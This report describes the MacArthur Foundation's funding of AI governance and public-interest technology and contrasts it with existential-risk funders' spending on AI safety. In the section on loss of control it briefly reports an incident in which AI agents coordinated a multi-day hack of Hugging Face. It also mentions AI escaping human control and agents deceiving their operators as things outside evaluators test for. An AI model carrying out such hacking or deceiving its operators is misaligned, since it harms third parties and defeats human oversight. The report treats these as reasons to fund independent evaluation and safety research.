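# The MacArthur Foundation as a funder of AI governance and public-interest technology

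## The foundation and how it came to fund technology

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation is a private grantmaking foundation in Chicago with assets of about $9 billion. It is best known for the MacArthur Fellowships, which the press calls "genius grants". It also funds work on climate change, criminal justice, local news and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the laws, standards and outside scrutiny that shape how companies and governments build and use AI. In October 2025 it helped found Humanity AI, a coalition of ten funders that pledged $500 million. MacArthur came to AI through research on children and digital media, and then through internet policy. It also made grants on nuclear weapons for about four decades, but that work was separate.

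### Origins, money and control

John D. MacArthur made his fortune in insurance, chiefly through Bankers Life and Casualty, and in real estate. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Our History*, his lawyer William Kirby persuaded him to set up a foundation, and the legal documents were complete on October 18, 1970. The foundation began making grants only after MacArthur died in January 1978, when it took over assets of roughly $1 billion and gave $50,000 each to Amnesty International and the California League of Cities. MacArthur had left no instructions about causes. "You guys will have to figure out what to do with it," he told the first board, whose members included his wife, his son Roderick, Kirby and the radio commentator Paul Harvey. The board can therefore take up a field such as AI, or drop one such as nuclear weapons, on its own judgement.

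That board had 11 members in December 2025, and the foundation had 223 staff, 14 of them in India and Nigeria, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Staff Demographics*. The board approves programme budgets and makes the final decision on new areas of work. Staff make grants within those budgets. For the larger programmes, according to the foundation's *How We Work*, a core team writes the strategy, colleagues from elsewhere in the foundation question it, and a small group of outside experts reviews it.

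The foundation held $9.2 billion at the end of 2024, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Investments*. US tax rules require a private foundation to pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year, and MacArthur had budgeted almost exactly that, $457 million, for 2025. Then the Trump administration froze foreign aid and, for a time, federal grants. John Palfrey, the foundation's president, called it "a major crisis for our sector", as Fortune (2025) reported, and promised a payout of at least 6 percent for two years. Palfrey's *Transparency for Accountability* (2026) estimated charitable spending for 2025 at $647 million, or 7.1 percent.

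Other published totals for 2025 differ because they count different things. Grants alone came to $538 million, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *FAQ* (2026). The $647 million also includes administrative costs and programme-related investments, which are loans and similar investments with a charitable purpose. The foundation's year-by-year record lists $561.6 million for grants and impact investments paid out in 2025, compared with $360.4 million in 2024 and more than $9.19 billion in total since 1978. The 2025 figure was far above that of any earlier year.

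The approved budget for 2026 is $622 million. In September 2026 the foundation extended the 6 percent floor through 2028. In *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028*, Palfrey (2026) expected the extension to add about $190 million over 2027 and 2028, roughly what the foundation spent beyond its original budget in 2025 alone. The founding documents require the foundation to last in perpetuity, so the target will return to 5.25 percent after 2028 unless the board acts again. Palfrey justified the increase by the funding crisis among non-profits, not by AI, so the larger totals are not evidence of a larger AI budget.

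The same caution applies to the $750 million in the foundation's October 2026 announcement, *Dedicating $750 Million to Impact Investments* (MacArthur Foundation, 2026). Impact investments are loans, equity stakes or guarantees meant to do social good and return the money. Palfrey (2026), in *Philanthropies*, described a revolving, long-term pool, 50 percent larger than before. The $750 million is the size of that pool, not a yearly sum or a gift. Under the old ceiling of $500 million, the foundation had committed $390.5 million by the end of 2024, nearly half of it in loans.

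### Big Bets, Enduring Commitments and Field Support

When Julia Stasch became president in 2014, the foundation's website listed 18 programmes, plus special projects and research networks. She thought this too diffuse. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that by the time she left in 2019, the foundation had closed or was closing 13 areas of work. She replaced them with a system, adopted in 2015, that sorts grantmaking by how long it should last and what it should achieve.

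A Big Bet is a programme with a large goal and a fixed end date, which the foundation reviews midway. Enduring Commitments go to causes the foundation regards as part of its identity, currently journalism and the city of Chicago. Field Support is smaller, continuing grantmaking to a limited number of key organisations in a field. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Field Support*, these grants also keep the foundation's staff well informed about a field that matters to their other work.

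The categories have different tests of success. The MacArthur Foundation's *Clarity of Purpose Table* says that the grants in a Big Bet should together achieve a time-limited goal, or contribute significantly to it, while Field Support grants should together produce "a stronger, more robust and resilient field". An evaluator can much more easily determine that a Big Bet missed its goal by the deadline than that a field has failed to become resilient enough.

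Under Stasch, the MacArthur Foundation made four Big Bets. The table lists their scheduled end dates, from the foundation's *New Work*, and the sums Inside Philanthropy reported in February 2024, when two of the programmes still had years to run.

| Big Bet | Scheduled end | Grants by early 2024 | Recipient organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Challenges | 2023 | $130.2 million | 94 |
| On Nigeria | 2024 | $139.5 million | 124 |
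| Criminal Justice | 2025 | $323.1 million | 127 |
| Climate Solutions | 2026 | $458.7 million | 138 |

The foundation has since started three programmes: Local News in 2024, then Native Self-Determination and AI Opportunity in 2025. It classes Local News and AI Opportunity as Big Bets, and Native Self-Determination under "Initiatives", a looser category for emerging challenges and new ways of working. None of the three continues a particular earlier programme. Under the foundation's stated rule, it will not reinstate a strategy that has ended, and new work may be related to old work but will not directly extend it.

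People who depend on the money have mixed feelings about this approach, which Inside Philanthropy called "strategic philanthropy on steroids and on a deadline". The case against it is that hard social problems take a long time to solve, so funding can end just as the work begins to show results. A large funder's exit does more damage. MacArthur supplied a quarter of all US foundation money for criminal justice reform between 2014 and 2018, and Jennifer Vollen-Katz, who runs a prison watchdog in Illinois, said there was "no denying the impact" of losing such a funder. Palfrey answered that a foundation that never ends programmes cannot change with the times or take on new grantees. Amir Pasic, dean of the Lilly Family School of Philanthropy at Indiana University, added that concentrated funding suits a problem where delay would do harm. Which side is right in a given field depends a good deal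 on whether another funder is there to take over.

MacArthur now funds AI work in two of these ways. Technology in the Public Interest, the Field Support programme, pays for research, policy work and practice on the governance of AI, especially evaluation (assessing how a system performs, including its risks) and auditing (checking it against a defined standard). Sears, the programme's director, and Castleberry, its programme officer, date its first Field Support strategy to 2020. AI Opportunity, the 2025 Big Bet, focuses on who creates, uses and benefits from AI, mainly in work and the economy. Only AI Opportunity has an end date, so grants for holding AI companies to account could continue after it closes. Field Support is not guaranteed to be permanent either, because MacArthur commits only to keeping such programmes responsive to conditions in the world.

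The form of a grant matters to recipients almost as much as its length. The foundation prefers general operating support, which a recipient may spend on anything within its mission, such as rent, salaries or an unforeseen project. In a published conversation about the independence of grantees with J. Nathan Matias, a Cornell researcher who studies the effects of online platforms, Palfrey said that the foundation makes such grants where it can and otherwise attaches as few restrictions as possible. Under an earlier strategy for the technology programme, the foundation likewise offered selected organisations general operating support "or the closest available equivalent". For a small group that audits AI systems, this support is worth more than its dollar value suggests, because the group can follow a new product or bill without first asking for permission. However, it makes results harder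 to trace to any one grant. It also doesn't protect grantees from losing their funding when a programme ends, as happened to grantees of the old Big Bets, who had praised the flexible money.

### From digital learning to public-interest technology

MacArthur's first large technology programme was Digital Media and Learning, to which it committed $50 million over five years in 2006. The programme studied how digital media were changing the way young people learn, play and take part in public life. Its best-known researcher was Mizuko (Mimi) Ito, a cultural anthropologist now at the University of California, Irvine. Over three years, her team interviewed more than 800 young people and spent over 5,000 hours observing them online. The researchers published their findings in 2008 and then in a book, *Hanging Out, Messing Around, and Geeking Out*. They found that most teenagers went online to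 keep up with friends they already had. A smaller number used the internet to pursue an interest in depth and learned a great deal from one another, often without a teacher.

The initiative put some of this into practice with YOUmedia, a space that opened in Chicago's main public library in 2009, where teenagers could drop in, use recording and design equipment, and work with mentors. Ito went on to lead a research network on "connected learning", its members' term for efforts to link young people's own interests to school and work. In the mid-2010s, while Stasch was narrowing the foundation's programmes, Connie Yowell, who had directed the initiative, left to run Collective Shift, a new non-profit that MacArthur funded to continue the work. Its online platform, LRNG, merged into Southern New Hampshire University in 2018.

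A way of working lasted inside the foundation. Talking to Matias, Palfrey cited Ito's network of scholars, activists, artists and librarians as something MacArthur had done well, then turned directly to the present technology programme. He said the foundation's job was to support people who were building such networks, "offer what help we can, and get out of the way". Matias's own research is an example of what such people do. In 2016 his Citizens and Technology Lab and the volunteer moderators of a large science forum on Reddit ran a field experiment on harassment, without the company's involvement. The measures they tested cut harassment by eight percentage points. The lab has since worked with communities to audit decision-making algorithms, which is close to the AI work that Technology in the Public Interest now funds.

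As a second step, MacArthur joined Ford, Knight, Open Society and Mozilla in 2015 to form the NetGain partnership, which was set up to work on the social effects of the internet. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *NetGain*, the five committed a combined $18 million to public-interest technology. Some of the money paid for fellowships that brought technologists into journalism, science and public policy, and some went to a programme that worked with civil society and government bodies on how technology affects civil liberties, civil rights and consumer protection.

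The funders behind "public-interest technology," then a new label, had public interest law in mind as a precedent. Inside Philanthropy's *A Force for Good* quotes Anne-Marie Slaughter, head of the think tank New America, who compared the task to the creation of that field a generation earlier and said that as many technologists as lawyers and economists should work for the public good. NetGain's $18 million from five large foundations was a modest start, but it gave MacArthur practice in acting jointly with other funders. Humanity AI is also a joint effort, with a pledge more than 25 times as large.

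Palfrey became president in 2019, four years after NetGain began, so he inherited the foundation's interest in technology, and his background made him an obvious person to build on it. From 2002 to 2008 he was executive director of Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society, where the subjects he worked on included government censorship of the web. In 2008 he chaired a task force on children's safety online for US state attorneys general and the social network MySpace, and he and the Swiss legal scholar Urs Gasser published *Born Digital*, a book about the first generation to grow up with the internet. He later ran the law school's library and, from 2012, Phillips Academy, a boarding school in Andover, Massachusetts. He had worked on law, children and the internet for two decades, longer than MacArthur had. The technology programme wrote its first Field Support strategy within about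 a year of his arrival.

### The MacArthur Fellows

The MacArthur Fellowships, the foundation's most famous grants, have little to do with this planning. Nobody can apply for one. Outside nominators, whose names the foundation keeps secret, propose candidates, and an independent committee weighs the candidates' creativity, their record and what the money might make possible. The committee sends its recommendations to the president and the board. In 2026 the foundation named 20 new Fellows and awarded them $800,000 each, according to Harvard Magazine's *Three Harvard Alumni and a Former Postdoc Named MacArthur Fellows* (2026). The foundation pays the money in instalments over five years and doesn't require Fellows to complete a project or submit a report.

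Several recent Fellows have done influential work on algorithms and AI:

- Danielle Citron (2019), a law professor, argued that online harassment is a civil rights problem and helped legislators draft laws against posting intimate images without consent. With Robert Chesney she also wrote an early legal analysis of deepfakes. One of its warnings was that once the public knows video can be faked, liars will find it easier to dismiss real recordings.
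- Mary L. Gray (2020), an anthropologist at Microsoft Research, wrote *Ghost Work* with the computer scientist Siddharth Suri. They studied people in the United States and India who label images, check content and do other piecework behind services that customers take to be automatic.
- Safiya Noble (2021), at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed in *Algorithms of Oppression* that a Google search for "black girls" had returned pornography on its first page. She traced such results to the commercial interests behind search engines.
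- Yejin Choi (2022), a computer scientist, works on common sense in language models. Her group assembled a large collection of everyday if-then knowledge (if someone pays a compliment, the other person will probably feel pleased) and trained models to extend it to new situations.
- Ruha Benjamin (2024), a sociologist at Princeton, argued in *Race After Technology* that tools which look neutral can reproduce older discrimination, because their designers build them on data and assumptions that already contain it.

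Four of these five Fellows study what technology does to people, and only Choi builds AI systems. That is close to the outlook of Technology in the Public Interest, but the way the foundation picks Fellows suggests that it did not plan the match. The class of 2025 is further evidence, because it included Sébastien Philippe, a specialist in nuclear security, two years after MacArthur had closed its nuclear programme.

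## Why MacArthur funds AI accountability, and why existential-risk funders choose differently

Technology in the Public Interest rests on the argument that a few companies have too much power over how AI develops, so people outside those companies must be able to check them. Existential-risk-focused funders start from the size of the possible harm, which is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and look for whatever might prevent it. Both arguments support independent testing of AI systems, but they lead funders to choose very different grantees.

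### From company power to outside checks

Sears and Castleberry think a handful of companies are gathering power on a scale with few precedents. The current version of the MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* says these companies are "ultimately beholden to investors, not the public", which gives them a reason to choose profit when it conflicts with public benefit. Their leaders also influence how other people think about AI. Sears and Castleberry describe executives who promise that AI will cure the world's problems, warn that it may end humanity, and talk of an endless race between countries, which they say raises company earnings. Such talk makes the companies' plan look inevitable, which discourages people from asking for a say in it.

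MacArthur concludes that outsiders must be able to test AI systems, write rules for them and enforce the rules. Sears and Castleberry accept that companies have a part in this work, but they don't trust them to set the standards or keep to them, given companies' incentives and behaviour so far.

The checking takes two forms: evaluation, which measures how a system performs, and audit, which compares it with a set standard. Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Evaluators run it on thousands of past cases and find that it ranks 6 percent of heart attacks too low, and 11 percent of those among women. These results are useful to the hospital, but an auditor needs a standard to decide whether the software passes, such as a rule that no group's error rate may exceed the overall rate by more than two percentage points. The software fails under that rule but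 might pass under one that covers only the overall rate, so an audit is only as good as its standard. That is a good reason for MacArthur to pay for legal and policy work alongside research on testing methods.

### Two strategies

MacArthur's first strategy was to try to build a field, and it turned to evaluation later. Sears and Castleberry recall that in 2020 the people working on the social effects of AI did not see themselves as a field. In the June 2022 version of *Technology in the Public Interest*, the foundation gave its goal as advancing equity and justice, and said that supporting organisations led by or serving historically marginalised people was central to its grantmaking.

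MacArthur's announcement of its current five-year strategy is undated, but it mentions Humanity AI, which began in October 2025. The *MacArthur Foundation* entry in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, includes a copy of the strategy from March 20, 2026. The strategy should therefore run until about 2030 or early 2031.

| | 2020 strategy | Current five-year strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Advance equity and justice by strengthening a field | Strengthen democratic oversight of AI, and innovation in governing it |
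| Subjects | AI, social media, surveillance, online speech | Chiefly AI |
| Approaches | Diverse organisations; networks; research on social effects; movement building; laws and norms | Research on evaluation and auditing; AI law, policy and enforcement; networks of practitioners in sectors such as health care and education |
| Expected outcomes | A diverse, well-connected field that can produce knowledge, adapt quickly and sustain itself | Shared evaluation and audit practices; laws and standards that civil society helps to shape; stronger expert networks; more research and journalism on AI's effects |

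The new outcomes are easier to check. In 2030 someone could find out whether a regulator had adopted a grantee's testing method, whereas it would be hard to tell when "a diverse ecosystem" had been achieved. But MacArthur has set no numerical targets for the outcomes and promises only to show that its grants contributed to them.

The emphasis on affected communities has also weakened. In March 2026 the strategy still said that accountability should be grounded in the experience of the communities most vulnerable to AI harms. The version online in December refers more generally to people, communities and society. Wording is weak evidence about grants, and Sears and Castleberry do promise methods that "center communities", but the change is in the same direction as the move away from the 2020 equity goal.

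MacArthur's earlier ambition to support better technology has also become less prominent. About a year after the first strategy began, Sears argued that regulation mostly limits what companies may do and doesn't produce better technology, so MacArthur should also support "affirmative visions" of what to build. None of the three current approaches focuses mainly on building technology.

National security and geopolitics is one of two further areas MacArthur is exploring. Sears's *Prioritizing Safety and Rights in AI Technology* attributes this interest to the spread of AI into warfare, intelligence and policing, where inaccurate output could harm national security and weak oversight could put human rights at risk. Experts told the programme that the field needed new ideas, more people from outside the usual circle of specialists and the richer countries, and closer study of the ties between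 technology companies and governments. Palfrey's *Countering the AI Arms Race* cites two precedents for cooperation, the G20's adoption of AI principles in 2019 and the creation of the Global Partnership on AI, led by France and Canada, a year later. Both arrangements are voluntary, however, and provide little evidence about whether rival states would give up a military advantage.

In many African countries the official language is English, which much of the population can't speak, so people have trouble using public services or taking part in the formal economy. In *Future Problem-Solving*, Palfrey (2025) explains how machine translation could help, with the example of Masakhane, an African AI translation project. Palfrey also sees a possible conflict of interest when technology firms support such work, because they may keep the resulting data for their own products.

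### Palfrey on AI and democracy

*Future Problem-Solving*, an essay in the journal Daedalus, gives the history behind MacArthur's distrust of self-regulation. After the internet opened to commerce in the 1990s, the US government left it largely alone for three decades, while companies promised to regulate themselves and to include the public in their plans. Palfrey thinks those promises failed and should serve as "a sort of reverse roadmap" for AI. Companies follow their business interests, and governments often lack technical skill, so foundations should pay for civil society to have a voice. Palfrey does not oppose the technology, and the essay opens with an imagined public system that would help officials compare climate policies by cost, chance of success and effect on different communities.

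In the same essay Palfrey sets aside the existential questions about AI, calling them "worthy of attention" and "well-covered elsewhere". He also sets aside the concentration of power in a few companies and states, which is the central concern of MacArthur's own programme, so readers can infer little about how seriously he takes the risk of extinction from his decision to leave it out.

The foundation's annual president's essays address the question a little more directly. In *Returning to Fundamental Truths, Building an Inclusive Future*, Palfrey (2025) calls AI "neither a panacea nor a poison" and says the people whom AI systems affect should help govern them. Palfrey also proposes barriers between AI systems, and between those systems and the physical world, to keep control as the systems become more powerful. Researchers who worry about AI escaping human control would recognise the idea.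 In *Overcoming Disruption by Reacting, Reexamining, and Reimagining the Future*, Palfrey (2026) returns to inevitability, arguing that people in a democracy are "not passive observers" and can still decide what AI becomes. Palfrey states this as a conviction and gives no procedure by which the public could overrule a company.

On September 12, 2026, the leaders of three of the largest AI companies seemed to agree that development at the frontier should slow down. The next day, in *Holding up more voices in this big week*, Palfrey (2026) called this good but insufficient, and took the promises "with a very big grain of salt" because the companies had a long record of charging ahead. He still judged three of the ideas being discussed "all sound": real third-party verification of alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), guardrails on technical development, and international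 cooperation, perhaps including treaties. An existential-risk funder could support all three. Palfrey then asked readers to listen to people other than the heads of AI companies, and suggested Alondra Nelson, a scholar who sits on MacArthur's board.

### How existential-risk funders choose

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, chooses which problems to work on before it chooses which organisations to fund. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* criticises the usual habit of picking a cause because it is familiar, moving or in the news. Coefficient compares causes by three criteria: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little attention it gets from others) and tractability (whether more money could produce progress). Cancer, for example, kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts about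 100 times as much research funding, so an extra dollar may well go further against tuberculosis. Over the past decade, Coefficient has given more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, which it found hard to predict.

AI scored high on the first two criteria when Coefficient began funding safety work in 2015, because a catastrophe could affect everyone and very few donors were paying attention. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, goes further. Its *Grantmaking* sets out a principle of "radical impartiality", which counts members of future generations as much as people alive now. If humanity survives, almost everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, so on this view even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a great deal. Longview adds that the same work protects people today. So a donor who does not care about the distant future can still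 accept the case if the danger is near enough.

Coefficient Giving's leaders increasingly expect powerful AI soon. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, began as a sceptic. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger admits half-expecting AI progress to slow in each of the last few years, and making less accurate predictions than people who expected powerful AI soon. Emily Oehlsen, the president, cites the rise of AI agents that write software and AI companies' growing revenue. Coefficient is preparing for "transformative" AI, meaning systems that would profoundly change society, to arrive within the next few years.

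Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* put the year's expected total at more than $1 billion, with $352 million committed in August alone. MacArthur's entire budget for 2026 is $622 million. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, $68 million over three.

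One of Longview's several funds, the *Frontier AI Fund*, supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Longview's agreement with Coefficient is not fully independent, because Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* records about $4 million towards Longview's running costs.

### Loss of control

Existential-risk funders worry most about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes and that nobody can stop. MacArthur staff tend to begin with harm that has already happened. In his 2025 president's essay, Palfrey mentions education, child protective services, housing and the justice system.

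In *Navigating the Rise of Advanced AI with Governance*, Sears points out that some people who warn of existential risk are eager to build the technology and profit from it. That is a good reason to distrust their motives, but it has no bearing on whether the risk is real. If anything, MacArthur's distrust of the companies supports the case for outside work on loss of control, because the reasons not to trust a company's own tests for bias are also reasons not to trust its tests of whether its software follows instructions.

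The evidence also goes beyond executives' warnings. In its September 2026 account, Coefficient mentions an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, helped investigate it independently. One incident can't establish that future systems will permanently escape control, but it makes the problem hard to dismiss as marketing.

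An audit of hospital software for unequal error rates would not look for this kind of behaviour. Somebody therefore has to fund work on loss of control separately, though not necessarily MacArthur. Technical safety has far more money than it had even two years ago, which counts against adding another large donor under Coefficient's own test of neglectedness. But Oehlsen names staff time as the main limit on Coefficient's work, so a funder with its own experts might find good projects that Coefficient has no time to investigate. A public list of strong proposals that went unfunded, with the reasons, would help settle whether the field needs more money or more people to give it out.

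### Law or technical research

MacArthur relies on laws, regulators and the groups that press government to act. In the United States the last two years have been discouraging for this approach. Soon after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Sears expected government action to change the companies' incentives. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but that summer Palfrey still listed it among the building blocks of a better policy. In September 2026 he wrote that political leaders were voicing concern but that "very little has actually changed", with bills pending in state legislatures and in Congress.

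Funding for technical research has grown much faster. Coefficient's technical safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Berger explains that more capable models had made safety experiments more productive, so the field was now short of money and talent rather than promising research directions. These figures don't measure whether AI has become safer. A developer can ignore a useful technique if adopting it is expensive or slow, and only law or public pressure will change that. Regulation also depends on technical research, because regulators can't require tests that don't exist yet.

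Coefficient seems to accept this, because it also funds policy work. According to Longterm Wiki's *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient ran a call for AI governance projects that closed in January 2026, and it has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Berger writes that Coefficient has no single theory of change (an account of how grants should lead to the desired result) for making AI go well. Coefficient and MacArthur disagree mostly about how much of their funding should go to each kind of work.

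The best evidence for MacArthur's approach would be a case in which a regulator used an independent test to delay or alter an AI product. The best evidence for technical research would be independent measurements showing that a new method had reduced dangerous behaviour in systems already in public use.

### Values or expected impact

In *Creativity and Learning with AI*, Mack and Sears describe MacArthur's approach to AI as "values-based". Palfrey writes that when the foundation considers a new field, it asks whether the problem is meaningful and whether philanthropy is well suited to help. It doesn't ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Coefficient considers that comparison the most important decision a donor makes.

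In practice the methods overlap. Sears has said that the technology programme favours work that private philanthropy must lead because nobody else can or will, which is the same criterion as neglectedness. Longview's equal concern for future generations is a moral judgement that calculation cannot supply. Coefficient divides its money among several moral outlooks because it sees no clear answer about which is right.

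*The Important/Neglected/Tractable Framework Needs to Be Applied with Care*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that the three criteria overlap. When few people work on a problem, it remains serious, and it looks solvable because nobody has tried the obvious remedies. Neglect alone can therefore raise a cause's score on all three criteria. Assessments of AI safety in 2015 were vulnerable to this error.

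Coefficient can nevertheless point to results. In 2019 it made a first grant of $250,000 to a student-run summer programme that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. MATS began with five fellows, now takes around 100 in each cohort, and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is an intermediate result, because more researchers may not make AI safer, but MacArthur has set no comparable figure for its own strategy. Longview writes numerical predictions for every grant it recommends. If it published them alongside the outcomes, and MacArthur put numbers on its four goals, outsiders could compare how well each side foresees the effects of its grants, though the data would not settle how much people not yet born should count.

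Both sides also see a danger in funders thinking they know best. Palfrey criticises "strategic philanthropy" that spends large sums on ideas that hurt the communities they were supposed to help. Berger warns Coefficient's staff against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

### Outside evaluation, and how far outside it is

The two kinds of funder agree most clearly on independent evaluation. Palfrey endorsed third-party verification of alignment, and MacArthur's strategy covers safety and security as well as rights. Coefficient funds Epoch's public benchmarks and Redwood, whose chief scientist helped examine the Hugging Face incident. They would often test for different things, such as whether a system treats patients unequally or whether an agent is willing to deceive its operators. But any outside evaluator needs access to the system, freedom to publish and an income that doesn't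 depend on the company's goodwill. If MacArthur's grantees won a legal right of access for auditors, alignment researchers could use it too.

Evaluators' independence depends partly on that of their funders, and both have ties to AI companies. Coefficient's largest funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and Anthropic named him among its investors when it announced its first large funding round in 2021. Coefficient also expects the AI boom to produce many new donors, and it encourages employees of leading AI companies to leave and start safety organisations. MATS alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. These links bring expertise that outsiders would struggle to acquire, but evaluators may also have friends or former colleagues at the companies they assess, or own shares in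 them.

MacArthur's money originally came from insurance and real estate, not AI. Even so, its $9 billion endowment would include shares in large technology companies if it holds a broad mix of stocks. The World Economic Forum's undated profile *Eric Sears* lists him as vice chair of the board of the Partnership on AI, whose members include AI companies. MacArthur also joined governments and technology firms in 2025 to launch Current AI, a $400 million public-interest foundation.

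Company-linked money now also reaches community groups. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, awarded $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 US community organisations in December 2025. It later completed its $50 million commitment and promised another $50 million for 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Unrestricted grants leave recipients free to criticise OpenAI, but a group that hopes for a second grant may hesitate. Any funder with a stake in an AI company may create the same hesitation. MacArthur and Good Ventures could therefore make their independence easier to judge by publishing their AI holdings, including those they own through investment funds, and the rules that keep those holdings from influencing grants.

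## Where the AI money has gone: MacArthur's own grants and two coalitions

In 2014, six years before Technology in the Public Interest had its first strategy, MacArthur gave $400,000 to Data & Society, a research institute in New York, for work on "intelligent systems", meaning software that exercises judgement in place of human managers in fields such as medicine and finance. The researchers were to look for legal and economic principles that held across those fields. That same year, MacArthur gave the institute more than twice as much, $875,000, to study privacy and trust in connected learning, the approach to education that had grown out of the foundation's digital media programme.

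### Grants to institutes and civil-society groups

By 2024 the MacArthur Foundation had given Data & Society 14 grants worth $4.76 million, according to the foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute*. Four of these, totaling $3.3 million, were for general support, which rose from $200,000 a year in the 2016 grant to about $467,000 a year in the 2024 grant. That money helps pay for research on how AI systems affect people, close observation of how data-driven technology changes jobs, and a group in which government officials and academics discuss AI regulation.

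Nobody can trace a particular MacArthur dollar to one of those projects, but the small project grants are easier to follow. In 2019, MacArthur gave $41,000 for a study of wage and price discrimination by ride-hailing companies in New York City and its possible effects on legally protected groups. In 2023, it gave $40,000 for work to implement the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of principles from the Biden White House.

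The Partnership on AI, whose members include more than 100 companies, universities and civil-society organisations, received $3.3 million between 2017 and 2025, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society*. All but $5,000 of it was general operating support. The foundation values the partnership as common ground for organisations that might otherwise have no reason to work together. But companies help run the partnership's work, which fits a little awkwardly with a strategy that doesn't trust companies to set the standards for AI. Sears has been vice chair of the partnership's board. A board seat shows a funder how a grantee operates, but it also gives the funder a reason to judge that grantee kindly, so someone without the connection should review each renewal.

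TechEquity, a California group that campaigns against economic inequality caused by the technology industry, received $469,000 in three grants in 2022 and 2023, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *TechEquity Collaborative*. The smallest, $19,000, supported a December 2023 summit on AI policy in California. TechEquity also works on behalf of the industry's contract workers. In *Safeguards for Tech's Shadow Workforce*, the foundation describes a worker named Ingle, who applied for a permanent job after being laid off from X. Over a number of weeks, she completed several interviews, a timed coding challenge and a full data analysis, but the job went to someone else. She later found another contract position. Her case explains why TechEquity does this work, but it doesn't show whether the group has improved conditions for contractors.

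These three organisations received about $8.5 million from MacArthur over 11 years, and some of that had little to do with AI. The coalitions MacArthur has joined since 2023 have announced much larger sums, which are much harder to trace.

### The $200 million of November 2023

On November 1, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI in London. On the same day ten foundations, MacArthur among them, committed to aligning their grants with five needs she had identified:

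- protecting democracy and people's rights and freedoms;
- using AI to innovate in the public interest;
- helping workers to thrive as AI changes their industries;
- making AI models and companies more transparent and accountable;
- developing international rules and norms.

Readers could easily have taken the foundations' figure of "more than $200 million" for a new fund, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy did in its headline, *10 Foundations Pool $200 Million for Efforts to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The same item disclosed that Ford, MacArthur and Open Society support the Chronicle financially. In *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, Beasley (2023) first wrote that the coalition "will invest at least $200 million", but further down reported that the foundations had invested $200 million so far and had not said how much more they would spend.

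The evidence suggests that the $200 million was mostly, and perhaps entirely, money that the foundations had already committed. In the joint statement, the MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, the funders wrote that they "are collectively contributing" the money, which could refer to new or existing commitments. But they also described their examples as "ongoing work" that "builds on years of investment". The Open Society Foundations, one of the ten funders, wrote more plainly in *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* that the group "collectively have $200 million invested in this field". The joint statement did not create a pooled fund, and the funders promised only to coordinate.

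The initiative could still have been useful without new money. The funders planned to review progress with people from other sectors in 2024, and a Ford spokesperson told Beasley that Ford hoped to recruit more funders and persuade them to give multi-year general operating support. Two years later, six of the ten (Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard) became founding members of Humanity AI. The other four (Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons, Open Society and Wallace Global Fund) were not founding members. So the working relationships lasted for most of the group, regardless of what happened with the five priorities.

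The link to Harris drew criticism from the right. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, called several funders "left-wing megadonors" and listed political donations by George Soros, who founded Open Society, and by Pierre Omidyar. MacArthur, Ford, Open Society, Democracy Fund and the White House did not immediately respond to its request for comment. Soros's donations have no bearing on whether AI companies need outside scrutiny. But the foundations' own statements did tie them to one administration. MacArthur's notice, *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* (2023), described grantmaking that "aligns" with Harris's framework, and Open Society thanked the White House for its leadership.

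The five priorities are general enough for a foundation to pursue under any president, but particular grants carry political risk. Data & Society's $40,000 project on the AI Bill of Rights, for example, needed a White House that wanted to use the document. The founders of Humanity AI named no politician when they announced their coalition in October 2025.

### How Humanity AI works

Humanity AI's $500 million pledge runs for five years. The coalition's founding members are the six foundations from 2023 and four others: the Doris Duke Foundation, the Lumina Foundation, the Mellon Foundation and Siegel Family Endowment. MacArthur and Omidyar Network co-chair it, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) reported that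 each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security.

Security has a broad meaning here. The MacArthur Foundation gives driverless cars and automated credit decisions as examples, while Omidyar Network mentions risks to sectors such as energy. Neither mentions AI systems that escape human control, the main worry of the existential-risk funders.

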